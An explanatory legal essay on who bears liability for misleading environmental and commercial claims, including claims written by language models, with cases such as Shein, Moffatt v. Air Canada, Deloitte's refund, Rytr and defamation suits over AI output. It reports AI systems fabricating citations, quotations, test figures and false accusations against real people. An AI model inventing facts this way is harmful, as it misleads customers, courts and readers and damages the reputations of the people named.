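Shein claimed on its Italian website that its printing method had saved 590,000 tonnes of water in four years, or 1.18 billion one-litre bottles. But that much water would fill only 590 million one-litre bottles. The larger number would be right for half-litre bottles, so someone may have changed the bottle size without changing the count.

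Italy's competition authority examined the claim about the bottles, among others, in its decision against the company that runs Shein's European sites (AGCM, 2025). Shein said its translation of some passages was perhaps not entirely accurate and called the errors minimal. It removed the bottle claim, along with claims that its printing used no water and that it put quality before quantity. The authority treated this as an admission that the statements were false, wrong or ambiguous. The decision doesn't say whether a person or a program did the translation, and its reasoning doesn't depend on the answer.

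Shein also promoted a clothing line with phrases such as "recycled materials" and "forest-safe fibres". A garment needed only 30% of these preferred materials to qualify, and at first shoppers could find the percentage only by moving the mouse over an icon on the product page. Shein argued that space was limited, but AGCM pointed out that the company had easily added the 30% figure to the collection's main page once the investigation began. The authority also refused to count the details in Shein's sustainability reports, because the claims didn't link to the reports and shoppers needed several clicks to reach them.

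Shein promised to cut its emissions by 25% by 2030 and reach net zero by 2050, but it lacked a plan for meeting these targets, and its emissions rose in both 2023 and 2024. It defended such statements as mere aspirations and legitimate boasting, which is essentially a puffery defence. Italy's competition authority (AGCM) rejected this defence because the statements promoted the brand and its products.

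In September 2024, Shein's site said that its 2050 target was "in line with" the net-zero standard of the Science Based Targets initiative, which assesses companies' climate goals, but Shein did not get the initiative's approval until May 2025. A model summarising a project file can easily change "submitted for approval under the standard" to "in line with the standard" in the same way, because the phrases differ by only a few words.

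Shein rewrote some of the disputed text in November 2024. The new wording referred to promoting "more circular practices" and "encouraging" suppliers to use a different printing method. AGCM found the new wording still too vague and concluded that the infringement was continuing. A firm that asks a language model to soften a challenged claim could easily get similarly vague text.

AGCM set the fine at €1 million, out of a possible €10 million, after considering the size of the Shein group, the number of people the site reached and the length of the infringement, which began in January 2023. The company it fined had revenue of just over €3 million in 2023, although the group's is far larger. AGCM also held Shein to a "heightened duty of care" because fast fashion pollutes so much, according to its English summary, *1 million euros fine imposed on Shein* (2025). A detergent maker might face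 the same argument.

### Missing documents and missing notices in France

The French fine on Shein was forty times as large, but most of the published findings concern prices. Investigators recorded the prices of several thousand products on the site, according to a written government answer published by the Assemblée nationale, the lower house of the French parliament. Khayat (2026) reports in *Prohibited Commercial Practices And Environmental Characteristics* that 57% of the advertised discounts the investigators checked were not discounts, 19% were smaller than advertised and 11% were price increases.

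The environmental part of the case concerned Shein's claim that it was a responsible company that would limit its impact by cutting greenhouse gas emissions by 25%. Shein couldn't prove its emissions claims and accepted the fine in a settlement, according to MLex's *Shein fined EUR40 million in France for misleading discounts and green claims* (2025). One fine covered both practices, so nobody can tell how much of it was for the unsupported claim. The French statement, as Khayat quotes it, gives no date, whereas the Italian site gave a 2030 deadline for a 25% cut. A language model that shortens a target can also drop its date.

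The French authority separately fined the company €1.098 million for omitting a compulsory notice on 732 products. French law requires sellers to state that clothes made of more than 50% synthetic fibre release plastic microfibres in the wash. In June 2026 France announced further fines of about €22 million on two Shein companies, and Shein said it would contest the fines, according to Reuters' *France fines Shein $26 million over consumer rule breaches; Shein to challenge*. Most of that sum was for defective order confirmations, but France again found missing microfibre notices, according to Digital Watch's *France fines Shein over consumer protection breaches*.

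A request for an attractive product description doesn't prompt a model to mention microfibres. A firm shouldn't rely on the model for such notices anyway. Ordinary software can read the fibre content from the product database and add the legally required sentence to every page that needs it.

### A slogan about a company's DNA

The German case shows that a slogan can lead to a penalty even if it sounds like puffery. DWS, Deutsche Bank's asset management arm, had called itself a leader in ESG (environmental, social and governance matters) and described ESG as "an integral part of our DNA". Frankfurt prosecutors concluded that the business did not fully match these statements and that DWS had not monitored the situation carefully enough, according to Insurance Journal's *Deutsche Bank's DWS Pays $27 Million in German Greenwashing Case* (2025).

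Investors have more reason than shoppers to take such language seriously, because they pay an asset manager to choose investments in a particular way. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) had already collected $19 million from DWS in 2023 because the firm had not carried out parts of its ESG policy as it had led investors to expect. The SEC also mentioned the DNA slogan, according to the trade news site Banking Dive. In both countries, the vague phrase became a problem because DWS lacked specific procedures to support it.

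DWS (2025) describes the prosecutors' finding as a "negligent infringement" that involved its documentation and control processes as well as its marketing. The prosecutors did not accuse DWS of deliberate deception. They based the fine on Deutsche Bank's total revenue, so a small marketing department can create a large liability for its parent company.

Language models readily describe a company as a leader because so many corporate reports do. Under a negligence standard, the prosecutor would then ask how the firm supervised the text. A firm would have a weak defense if it let a model write to investors and had nobody check the result against its actual investment process.

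### Claims that were true of only part

Vanguard told Australian investors that it screened the bonds in an "ethically conscious" fund against environmental and social criteria, but about 74% of the fund by market value was in securities that nobody had researched or screened. The Australian Securities and Investments Commission, which took action against Vanguard, also won A$11.3 million from the pension provider Mercer in 2024. Mercer had said that its "Sustainable Plus" options excluded companies involved in carbon-intensive fossil fuels, alcohol and gambling, but the options held shares in dozens of such companies.

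A model given only a fund's investment policy would make these errors even if it summarized the policy accurately, because the policy describes what the fund is supposed to hold. Someone has to check the claim against the fund's list of investments. Likewise, a purchasing policy that prefers recycled plastic doesn't show that a particular bottle contains any.

Keurig told Canadians that they could recycle its coffee pods by peeling off the lid and emptying the grounds. Canada's Competition Bureau found that few recycling programmes outside British Columbia and Quebec accepted the pods, and that some programmes required further steps. Keurig agreed to pay a C$3 million penalty, give C$800,000 to an environmental charity and change its packaging. A retailer that has a model rewrite one product page for many regions risks the same error, because a recycling claim that is true in Vancouver may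 be false in Toronto.

Keurig's parent company later faced a related case in the United States. It had said in its annual reports that tests with recycling facilities confirmed that the pods could be recycled, but omitted that two of the largest American recycling companies had raised serious doubts about accepting them. The company paid $1.5 million in 2024 to settle, without admitting or denying the findings. A model that summarises test results for an annual report could leave out the same doubts, particularly if they were in emails and the successful tests were in a report.

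### Cases brought by environmental groups

In Europe, environmental groups can also take advertisers to court. In October 2025 a Paris court ordered TotalEnergies to remove statements about its goal of carbon neutrality by 2050 and its role in the energy transition, and to pay €8,000 to each of three groups. Notre Affaire à Tous, one of the three, analyses the judgment in *Le droit de la consommation à l’épreuve du greenwashing climatique* (2026). The same court has also ruled against a bottled-water maker over the phrases "carbon neutral" and "100% recyclable", according to Residuos Profesional's *Condena por greenwashing en Francia a un fabricante de botellas de agua* (2026). In Germany, Deutsche Umwelthilfe's *Greenwashing bei Unilever gestoppt* reports that the group stopped Unilever's misleading advertising of a potato dumpling dough and won a ruling of principle on the word "sustainable".

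The sums in the TotalEnergies case were trivial for an oil company. For a retailer with machine-written pages, an order to remove a claim may cost more than the payments. The retailer has to find every page that makes the claim, including pages where the model worded it differently, and a court may impose daily penalties until the claim is removed from all of them.

### *Moffatt v. Air Canada*

The best-known case about a firm's responsibility for machine-written text concerned C$650.88 in airfare. Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, and Moffatt looked on Air Canada's website for a flight from Vancouver to Toronto. The site's chatbot said that a customer who had already travelled could still apply for the airline's reduced bereavement fare within 90 days of buying the ticket. Moffatt bought tickets at the normal price, flew and applied for a refund of the difference.

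Air Canada refused because its policy did not allow applications after travel. The chatbot's answer had linked to a page that said so. Moffatt had kept a screenshot of the conversation, and the airline eventually admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words", according to the legal magazine Business Law Today. Air Canada offered a C$200 coupon, which Moffatt turned down.

Moffatt took the case to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, an online body for small disputes. The legal claim was negligent misrepresentation, which means carelessly giving someone wrong information that they reasonably rely on to their cost. The law firm Lerners lists what the tribunal had to find:

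1. Air Canada owed Moffatt a duty of care.
2. Its statement, made through the chatbot, was untrue, inaccurate or misleading.
3. It made the statement negligently.
4. Moffatt relied on the statement.
5. Moffatt lost money as a result.

Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, "including a chatbot". The tribunal said this implied that the chatbot was "a separate legal entity" responsible for its own actions, and called this "a remarkable submission". The well-known "separate legal entity" argument is therefore the tribunal's interpretation of the airline's position.

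The argument fails even if the chatbot is like a human employee, because a company is normally responsible for what its employees tell customers in the course of their work. A chatbot is not a legal person, so a customer couldn't sue it, and if the airline weren't responsible either, nobody would be. The tribunal said Air Canada was responsible for everything on its website, whether it came from an ordinary page or from the chatbot.

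The airline also argued that Moffatt could have found the correct rule elsewhere on the site. The tribunal saw no reason why customers should have to check one part of a company's website against another. An advertiser who relies on a link to correct a chatbot's answer would face the same objection.

In deciding the negligence claim, the tribunal found that Air Canada "did not take reasonable care to ensure its chatbot was accurate" (quoted in Thompson, 2024, *Airline ordered to compensate a B.C. man*). The airline had not explained how the chatbot worked or what it had done to keep the answers accurate. A firm with good test records might be able to show reasonable care, so the case doesn't establish that a company is liable for every wrong answer.

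*Moffatt* is also a weak precedent. The tribunal's decisions do not bind other courts. Hedley (2024), in *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, called it a low-level decision with a rather superficial analysis, though he expected many similar cases. It isn't known whether the chatbot used a language model, and a system running in November 2022 may well have used scripted answers. Sookman (2024), in *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, regards the ruling as a small step beyond earlier law on pre-programmed tools, and the step was even smaller if the chatbot was scripted. However, a firm has less control over what a language model writes than over a script, which seems a reason to take more care with a language model.

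### Deloitte's refund to the Australian government

In July 2025, Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations published a report it had commissioned from Deloitte for about A$440,000. The report reviewed an automated system that penalises welfare recipients who miss their obligations. Christopher Rudge, a researcher at the University of Sydney, noticed references to academic works that did not exist. The report also contained an invented quotation attributed to a federal court judgment.

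The department published a corrected version that October. The new version disclosed that Deloitte had used GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, for part of the work. It omitted the invented quotation and more than a dozen of the original references. Deloitte agreed to repay the last instalment of its fee. The department said the report's findings and recommendations had not changed.

Deloitte had written and delivered the report, and it bore the cost even though the model ran on the department's own licensed computer system. If the department had used the report in public statements, it would have had to answer for those statements itself.

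This was a commercial settlement, not a court ruling, so it sets no legal standard, but it shows how late such errors can be found. Neither a large professional firm nor its client caught the fabricated references in review. An outside reader who knew the field found them. A false claim about a detergent's biodegradability may go unnoticed for longer, because few customers know the scientific literature.

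### Two other cases of machine-produced text

In 2024, the regional court in Kiel, Germany, held the operator of a business information website responsible for a false announcement published by its software. The software had matched a public notice to the wrong company, and the site announced that this company faced removal from the official register for lack of assets. The operator argued that no person had been involved, but the court reasoned that the operator had chosen to publish through software that worked without human checks.

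In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), a federal judge in New York fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 after they filed a document that cited court decisions invented by ChatGPT. The judge saw nothing improper in using an AI tool, but imposed the fine largely because the lawyers stood by the decisions even after their opponents and the court had been unable to find them.

These four cases concern a refund policy, a consulting report, a company's finances and a court filing, so none is a ruling on a product claim written by a language model. The FTC's case against Workado concerned a claim about an AI tool, and its case against Rytr concerned the seller of a writing tool. The rule that an advertiser is responsible for product claims its model writes therefore has to be inferred from general advertising law. The inference is fairly safe, because that law already covers misleading claims that nobody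 intended.

### What "the model wrote it" can change

Suppose two detergent makers each publish a claim, invented by a language model, that their product biodegrades in 28 days. The first publishes its draft without reading it. The second checks each claim against its evidence file, but a reviewer confuses two similar products and approves the sentence.

Both makers have broken the rule. The FTC can obtain an order to stop without proving knowledge, as in the POM case, and an Australian court can find a breach without finding intent.

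The difference in care matters where the law requires fault. A customer who sued for negligent misrepresentation, as Moffatt did, would have a harder case against the second maker. The first maker could argue that it did not expect the model to invent a test, but this is unlikely to persuade a court. Developers warn that their models make mistakes, so a firm can reasonably be expected to plan for them.

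Care also affects the size of a penalty. In Australia, the second maker could point to its training, checks and lack of intent, and expect a lower penalty than the first. In the United States, the FTC usually can't fine a firm for a first misleading advertisement, but it can seek fines if the firm breaks an FTC trade rule and knew, or should have known, that the conduct was deceptive.

Some countries go further and allow a defence for firms that took care, such as Canada's due diligence defence. British law has a similar defence against criminal charges over misleading marketing. The trader must show that the offence resulted from a mistake, another person's act or something else beyond its control, and that the trader took all reasonable precautions. A claim invented by a model might count as a mistake or as the vendor's fault. The first maker would still fail to establish the defence, because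 it did not take reasonable precautions.

A log showing that a checker flagged the 28-day claim and a manager published it anyway would be strong evidence of knowledge, much like the senior managers' concerns at Clorox. This gives firms a bad reason not to keep logs. Keeping them and acting on the flags is better, because a firm without records would struggle to prove due diligence.

A firm can more easily control what it does after it learns of the error. Clorox stopped supplying its bags once it knew of the investigation, admitted the breaches and cooperated, all of which a court may take into account. The lawyers in *Mata*, by contrast, stood by their invented cases after the court questioned them. If a firm removes an invented claim on the day it discovers the error, it can at least say that it never knowingly published the claim.

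A notice such as "AI-generated answers may contain errors" probably does little to reduce a firm's liability. In the Clorox case, even an accurate explanation on the same packet did not correct a prominent headline. A general warning gives the customer less information, since the customer can't tell from it which statement is wrong.

### Regulators that search for claims automatically

Regulators used to depend heavily on complaints, so a false claim on one page among a million could easily go unnoticed. Britain's Advertising Standards Authority now runs software that collects online advertisements in bulk, uses AI to pick out those that may break the rules, and passes them to its staff. The system processed about 28 million advertisements in 2024, up from 3 million the year before. More than nine in ten of the advertisements changed or withdrawn through the authority's action in 2024 came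 from this work.

The UK's Advertising Standards Authority looks for environmental claims in advertisements, among other subjects. In December 2023 it ruled against Air France, Lufthansa and Etihad over search advertisements with phrases such as "fly more sustainably". In December 2025 it ruled against Nike, Superdry and Lacoste over search advertisements that used "sustainable". Search advertisements contain only a few lines of text, which leaves little room for the details that could make a broad claim acceptable.

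The authority's software, like a firm's own word filter, can find "sustainable" in millions of advertisements but can't check whether a detergent's emissions really fell by 12%. Automated monitoring is therefore more likely to catch vague language than precise claims that are made up. But once an advertisement is under review, the authority can ask for the evidence behind every objective claim in it, so a maker asked about "eco-friendly" may also have to explain where the 28-day test came from.

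## The liability of writing-tool vendors and model developers

The detergent maker is liable for the claim about the invented 28-day test once it publishes that claim, but the vendor's tool wrote it using the developer's model. This raises the question of whether the vendor and the developer are also liable. Regulators have long faced a similar question about advertising agencies, which also write claims for other firms to publish.

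### Advertising agencies

In the United States, an advertising agency shares liability for a deceptive advertisement if it knew or should have known that the claims were false or deceptive. Agencies should therefore ask clients what evidence they hold, as TMCA's *Ad Agency Liability* recommends.

The agency Marketing Architects made radio advertisements for a client's weight-loss products. It later paid $2 million to settle with the FTC and Maine's attorney general, at the time the largest payment by an agency in an FTC case, according to Manatt's *Ad Agency Pays FTC $2M in Record Deal*. The FTC argued that the agency knew the claims lacked scientific support. It based this partly on a complaint it had filed in 2014 against another of the agency's weight-loss clients, the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit reports. By the same reasoning, a vendor that learns from one customer's case that its tool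 invents test results has been warned that the tool may do the same for other customers.

The FTC charged the advertising agency TBWA over a faked demonstration in a Nissan commercial, a move that Crowell & Moring's *FTC Targets Car Maker–and its Advertising Agency–for Deceptive Demonstration* calls unusual. According to LexBlog, the FTC has generally pursued agencies over the claims an advertisement makes rather than the quality of the science behind it. An agency should notice when a client who says "tests show" has no test, but the FTC is less likely to blame it for missing a flaw in the client's laboratory method.

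The agency rule fits a vendor whose staff write or approve a customer's pages. It fits the vendor of a self-service tool less well, because nobody there reads the draft or knows what evidence the customer has. The FTC has a different doctrine for such vendors.

### Means and instrumentalities

A business that gives others the means to deceive consumers can itself break the FTC Act, even if it never deals with those consumers. Lawyers call this "means and instrumentalities" liability. *Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson* (2024) traces it to a 1922 Supreme Court case about Winsted Hosiery, a clothing company that labelled its products as wool when they were not. The company argued that it had deceived nobody because its retailers knew the labels were false. The Court held it responsible because it had given them a way to defraud shoppers.

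Later cases involved suppliers of mislabelled art, punchboards made for illegal lotteries, and sales material for pyramid schemes. The doctrine can also cover a harmless product if the supplier knows it is being misused. In *Waltham Watch v. FTC* (1963), a clockmaker had licensed its famous name to a business that used the name to pass off other companies' clocks. Licensing a name is ordinarily lawful, but the clockmaker knew of the fraud and did nothing.

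### The complaint against Rytr

Rytr sold a writing assistant with 43 "use cases", including product descriptions and Google search advertisements. A subscription with unlimited output cost $29 a month. In September 2024 the FTC accused the company of breaking the law over only one of these use cases, "Testimonial & Review", which drafted customer reviews from a few keywords.

In one example from the FTC's *Complaint*, a user entered only "this product" and "dog shampoo", and the feature returned a review written as if by a delighted owner whose dog was shedding less and had a shinier coat. The FTC alleged that such details, which were unrelated to the user's input, would almost certainly be false for anyone who published them.

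The FTC also cited Rytr records showing that 24 subscribers had each generated more than 10,000 reviews. One had produced over 83,000 about packing and moving services, a number that is hard to explain by honest use. Another had produced more than 39,200 in a single month for "replica" handbags and watches.

In a two-count complaint, the FTC accused Rytr of supplying the means and instrumentalities for deception, and of an unfair practice likely to flood the market with fake reviews. The agency said the review-writing feature had little or no legitimate use.

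Rytr settled without admitting or denying the allegations, and the FTC approved the final order in December 2024 by three votes to two. The FTC's *Decision and Order* barred Rytr for 20 years from selling any service "dedicated to or advertised, promoted, or offered as" generating reviews. Under that wording, Rytr could still sell a general writing tool that could also write a review on request. The order did not cover product descriptions, although the same software could presumably invent details in those too.

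### The dissents

Ferguson and Melissa Holyoak, the two Republican commissioners, voted against the case. Ferguson pointed out that the FTC had not identified any published review written with Rytr. He also thought the FTC's theory would cover the makers of pencils, printers and word processors, since somebody could use any of these to write a false review. He would have required proof that Rytr knew, or had reason to know, that a customer would use the tool to break the law. He conceded that he might have supported the complaint if the tool had no legitimate use.

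Holyoak (2024), in *Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Melissa Holyoak*, argued that a supplier is liable under this doctrine only for its own misrepresentations, and that Rytr had made none. Users chose the tone of each review, whether it would be favourable and whether to post it. She also saw some value in the invented details, because a dog owner who reads in a draft that the shampoo reduced shedding might remember that shedding had increased, and correct the review.

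The pencil comparison is weaker than the rest of Ferguson's argument, because a pencil does not add facts that the writer never had in mind. Holyoak's reply works only if the user can recognise the mistake. The dog's owner can, but an employee who reads that a detergent biodegrades in 28 days can't correct it from memory and has to look for a test in the evidence file.

### The order set aside

On 22 December 2025, the FTC set aside the Rytr order with the company's consent. Its only members at the time were Ferguson, the chairman, and Mark Meador, both Republicans, according to Broadband Breakfast's *FTC Vacates Consent Order Against AI Company Rytr* (2025). President Trump's AI Action Plan had directed the FTC to review past orders and to seek to change or cancel any that unduly burdened AI innovation. Inside Privacy's *FTC Sets Aside Rytr Final Order* reports that the Rytr decision was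 the first time the FTC had acted on that directive.

In the FTC's *Order Reopening and Setting Aside Order*, the two commissioners listed three situations in which the doctrine may apply, and found that the complaint fitted none of them:

1. The supplier gives sellers deceptive marketing material, which they use on consumers. The FTC had not alleged that Rytr itself created such material, only that its customers might have.
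2. The product is inherently deceptive. Rytr's tool had honest uses, such as producing a first draft for a customer to edit.
3. The supplier knows, or has reason to know, that its customer will use the product to break the law. The FTC had shown that some users generated thousands of reviews, but not that Rytr knew they were using them to deceive.

They also rejected the unfairness count, because the complaint had neither shown that the tool was likely to injure consumers nor weighed its benefits.

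The commissioners' finding on marketing material is open to question. They evidently treated the customer as the creator and the software as an instrument, although the 2024 complaint alleged that Rytr's service "created false and deceptive written content". Their view is easy to accept when the customer supplies the facts, but much harder to accept when the tool makes them up.

The FTC still uses the means and instrumentalities doctrine. In May 2026 it announced a case about "Active Listening", an advertising service that supposedly used AI to listen to conversations near smart devices but, according to the FTC, consisted of reselling email lists. The FTC charged Cox Media Group, which sold the service, and accused two smaller firms of giving Cox the means to deceive customers through marketing materials, sales pitches and answers to customers' questions. The Desk's *FTC finalizes settlement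 with Cox Media over AI-based advertising product* (2026) reports that Cox agreed to pay $880,000 and the other two firms $25,000 each, and that the settlements became final in August. DLA Piper's *FTC AI-washing action underscores enforcement in business-to-business context* (2026) describes this as a traditional use of the doctrine, because the smaller firms had provided the deceptive material themselves.

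### A green-claims generator

A vendor's tool for writing environmental copy might rewrite only the facts that the customer supplies. A less cautious tool might take a product name and return a finished paragraph, including percentages that nobody entered.

| What the FTC requires | Tool that rewrites supplied facts | Tool that invents figures |
|---|---|---|
| Deceptive marketing material from the vendor | Only if the vendor's templates or instructions add claims | Yes, if the draft counts as the vendor's statement; the Rytr decision suggests that it doesn't |
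| An inherently deceptive tool | No | Probably not, if customers can correct the draft |
| Knowledge of misuse | Only with information about a particular customer | The same, though complaints about invented figures make it easier to prove |

The looser tool brings its vendor closest to liability over marketing material. It gives the detergent maker a false claim about a test, and the maker repeats it to shoppers, much as Cox repeated its suppliers' sales pitches. But people at those suppliers chose what to tell Cox, while no employee of the vendor chose the 28-day figure. The vendor's position would be worse if its staff had written the claim into a template or instructed the model to "include specific environmental statistics" whether or not the customer provided any, because they would then have decided that the tool should produce unsupported claims.

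Almost any writing tool would fall outside the rule on inherently deceptive products, because a customer who has evidence for their claims can use it honestly. The rule would cover a generator of fake certification seals, and it might cover a tool with a button marked "greenwash".

A vendor may know that language models fabricate without knowing that a particular customer will publish a fabrication. If a competitor sends the vendor proof that the detergent maker has no test to support its claim, and the vendor keeps generating that claim for the maker's pages, the vendor's position looks much more like that of the clockmaker in *Waltham Watch*. A vendor that retains none of its customers' drafts is less likely to discover by itself that a customer is publishing a fabrication.

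Who made the statement also affects how much the vendor has to know to be liable. Ferguson quotes an earlier FTC statement that the originator of a false claim is liable if it had "reason to expect that consumers may possibly be deceived". If the vendor counted as the originator and its own tests showed that the tool regularly invents figures, it could hardly deny having reason to expect deception. If the customer is the originator, the FTC has to prove that the vendor knew about the customer's misuse.

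No court reviewed either Rytr decision, and a future FTC with different members could return to the agency's 2024 view. State attorneys general do not have to agree with the FTC. A competitor might also sue the vendor, since a federal appeals court held in *Duty Free Americas v. Estée Lauder* (2015) that the Lanham Act covers contributing to another firm's false advertising. The competitor would have to show that the vendor intended to take part in the false advertising or actually knew about it, which would again be difficult with a self-service tool.

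### Product liability in the European Union

Model developers are further removed from the published claim than writing-tool vendors are. The EU's new Product Liability Directive makes manufacturers pay for harm from defective products without proof of fault, and it expressly treats software as a product. It covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026.

The directive doesn't provide a way to sue the developer of a model that fabricates claims when the only loss is financial. It compensates only people, not companies, and only for injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property, and the loss or corruption of data. Its preamble excludes purely financial loss as a ground for liability. A shopper who paid €2 extra for a detergent that doesn't biodegrade has lost only money. So has a detergent maker that has to pay a fine or destroy its labels, and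 as a company it couldn't claim in any case.

A claimant would also have to deal with the rule that information is not a product. In the *Krone* case of 2021, the EU's Court of Justice considered a newspaper tip that injured a reader by recommending leaving grated horseradish on the skin for two to five hours instead of minutes. The court held that the bad advice did not make the newspaper a defective product. The new directive keeps this distinction between information and products for the content of digital files, but does not settle how it applies to a language model's output. A developer could argue that its model is a product but that the model's sentences are information. A claimant could reply that producing sentences is what the software does, so bad ones are a defect in the software.

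The answer matters more when a false claim causes injury. If a model falsely writes that a detergent is safe to mix with bleach and a buyer inhales the fumes, the directive covers that kind of harm. The detergent maker would still be the easiest defendant, since a product can be defective because of its labelling or presentation. A claim against the vendor or developer would have to overcome the argument about information.

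### The withdrawn AI Liability Directive

In 2022, the European Commission proposed a companion law, the AI Liability Directive, which would have helped people claim damages when someone's fault in building or using an AI system caused them harm. National law would have defined the harm, so financial loss could have counted in countries that compensate it. In some circumstances, courts could have presumed that a defendant's fault had caused the system's output, instead of requiring the claimant to prove it.

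The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposed AI Liability Directive because it saw no prospect of agreement, and it did so that October. The directive would have given claimants in greenwashing cases only limited help. It would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence only about high-risk systems, and copywriting tools are not normally in that category. For other systems, courts would have presumed a causal link between the developer's fault and the system's output only if they found it excessively difficult for the claimant to prove one. The claimant would still have had to show that the developer was at fault. Without the directive, a buyer or competitor has to rely on each country's ordinary law of negligence and unfair competition.

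### What developers must tell vendors

The EU's AI Act regulates what developers disclose, not who is liable for a false claim. Since August 2025, the developer of a general-purpose model has had to give businesses that build the model into their own systems enough documentation to understand its capabilities and limitations. The documentation must include the model's intended tasks, its acceptable use policy, its input and output formats, and the type and origin of its training data. The European Commission has been able to enforce these duties since August 2026.

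The vendor of a writing tool is entitled to this documentation, but the detergent maker is not if it only uses the tool, so it has to ask the vendor. Developers of free, open-source models don't have to provide the documentation unless their models are powerful enough to pose what the Act calls systemic risk.

The list of contents does not include a fabrication rate. The Act requires the instructions for a high-risk system to state how accurate it is, but this does not apply to an ordinary copywriting tool. A developer might satisfy the Act with a general warning that its model can produce false statements. The vendor would then know to build in some checks, but not whether to expect an invented figure on one product page in ten or one in a thousand.

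The model developer's documentation could still affect a later dispute. If the developer warned that the model often invents numbers when the input contains none, a vendor that lets customers generate copy from a product name alone will struggle to argue that it didn't expect invented numbers.

### Section 230 in the United States

American developers may have a defence that European ones lack. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996 bars courts from treating an online service as the publisher or speaker of information that someone else provided, which is why people generally can't sue a social network over a user's post. The protection does not cover information that the service is even partly responsible for creating or developing.

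The Section 230 defence is strong if a detergent maker types in "biodegrades in 28 days" and the tool only corrects the grammar, because the maker provided the claim. It is much weaker if the maker types "laundry detergent" and the tool adds the 28-day claim. No other person wrote that this detergent biodegrades in 28 days, so it is difficult to say who else provided the information, although the developer could argue that a model merely recombines what other people have written, in response to a user's request. At a Supreme Court hearing in 2023, Justice Neil Gorsuch suggested that AI-generated text would go beyond what Section 230 protects. The court did not rule on the question, which remains unsettled.

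*FTC v. LeadClick Media* (2016), a marketing case from before language models, supports the narrower reading. LeadClick ran a network of marketers who promoted diet products through fake news sites. A federal appeals court held that Section 230 didn't protect the company, partly because it had helped develop the deceptive content. Whether or not Section 230 protects vendors and developers, it doesn't protect the detergent maker for copy that it adopts and publishes as its own.

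### Defamation suits over model output

Courts have considered responsibility for a model's false statements mainly in defamation cases, where somebody claims that a statement damaged their reputation.

In *Walters v. OpenAI*, ChatGPT falsely told a journalist that the radio host Mark Walters had been accused of embezzlement. The journalist did not publish the claim. A Georgia court ruled for OpenAI in May 2025, after both sides gathered evidence. Disclaimers had warned the journalist that ChatGPT could be wrong, and the court found that a reasonable reader in that position would not have taken the answer as fact. Walters also had no evidence that anyone at OpenAI could have known this particular answer would probably be false.

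Google has had less success so far with a similar defence. The activist Robby Starbuck sued it over 22 statements by its AI products, including invented accusations of sexual assault and an invented criminal record. In July 2026 a Delaware judge refused to dismiss the case (*Starbuck v. Google LLC*, Adams, 2026). The judge distinguished *Walters* because that court had seen the disclaimers and the circumstances in which the journalist read them, while Google sought dismissal before any evidence had been presented. Starbuck had also written to Google's legal department twice before the statements in question appeared.

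The ruling is little indication of who will win. At this stage, Delaware requires only that success be possible, and Adams even credited a Google chatbot's output stating that it had given false information about Starbuck to 2,843,917 users. Google assumed for the purposes of its motion that a model's output can be defamatory, and none of its three arguments relied on Section 230, so the ruling did not decide that question or whether Section 230 applies.

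*Wolf River Electric v. Google* is closer to a commercial dispute. Google's AI Overviews, the summaries at the top of its search results, allegedly stated that Minnesota's attorney general had sued the solar company. According to the complaint, Google cited numerous sources, but none contained this claim. PPC Land's *Minnesota solar company sues Google over false AI-generated claims* reports that former customers told Wolf River they had cancelled after seeing it. One cancelled contract was worth $150,000, and Wolf River put its total losses for 2024 at $24.7 million.

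The Volokh Conspiracy's *Google Missed Key Deadline in Suit Alleging Google's AI Libeled Business* (2026) considers Wolf River's suit against Google considerably stronger than some earlier cases, because Wolf River doesn't appear to be a public figure and seems to have evidence of real losses. American public figures have to prove that the defendant knew a statement was false or recklessly ignored that possibility, while private plaintiffs often need to prove only negligence. In January 2026 a federal judge sent the case back to a Minnesota state court because Google had missed the deadline for moving it to federal court. The judge did not decide whether Google is liable.

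In a third case against Google, James Keene alleges that AI Overviews described him as serving a life sentence for murder. Bot Mutiny's *Keene Amends Defamation Suit Against Google* (2026) reports that a federal judge in Illinois let part of the case proceed in September 2026 and that Keene added further statements to his complaint in October. Mealey's' *Google* (2026) describes a January brief, apparently in the same case, in which Google argued that its disclaimers would stop ordinary users from believing that AI Overviews conveyed facts, an awkward argument given that the product exists to answer questions.

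The Munich Regional Court in Germany held Google directly responsible for AI Overviews that wrongly linked two publishers to scams, and issued a temporary injunction (UTS, 2026). Google argued that the content was not its own, but the court disagreed because the overviews did more than present a list of links, according to ASIS International. The publishers had sent Google a cease-and-desist letter, but the false information had stayed up. The ruling is preliminary, and Google announced in June 2026 that it would appeal (Foo, 2026, *Google to challenge German ruling saying it is liable*).

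These cases apply only partly to product claims. An AI Overview goes straight to the public, so Google acts as both developer and publisher. A writing tool delivers a draft to a business customer, who has usually agreed to check it and decides whether to publish. The customer's position is closer to that of the journalist in *Walters*, which favours the vendor. But the disclaimers that helped OpenAI were shown to the person who read the answer. A shopper who reads the detergent label never sees the vendor's warning, so the warning may protect the vendor if the detergent maker sues, but not the maker if the shopper does.

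Defamation law also requires harm to someone's reputation, and the claim that a detergent "biodegrades in 28 days" harms no one's. If the model adds that a named rival's detergent poisons fish, the rival can sue over that sentence, and may try to sue the vendor as well as the maker of the advertised detergent. The cases suggest that the rival should first send the vendor a written complaint, because a defendant that ignores a specific complaint finds it harder to plead ignorance.

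### Contract terms

Contracts usually decide which of the three businesses bears a loss, and standard terms leave most of it with the deploying firm. The OpenAI and Anthropic terms in force in 2025 made customers responsible for checking that output was accurate and suitable before they used it, with human review where appropriate. Anthropic's commercial terms also required customers to warn their own users not to rely on factual statements without checking them.

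Both developers promised to defend and indemnify business customers against certain intellectual property claims by outsiders, such as claims of copyright infringement. These indemnities did not cover a fine for greenwashing or a lawsuit over an unsupported claim. OpenAI's terms for individual users instead required any business that signed up under them to indemnify OpenAI against outsiders' claims arising from the business's use of the service. A firm whose marketing staff use personal ChatGPT accounts may have accepted that term without knowing it.

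The terms also capped damages, commonly at what the customer had paid over the previous 12 months. Suppose the detergent maker pays its vendor $29 a month, the price of Rytr's unlimited plan, and has to spend $200,000 on new labels because of an invented claim. Under such a cap, the detergent maker could recover at most $348 of that, even if it proved that the vendor had broken the contract.

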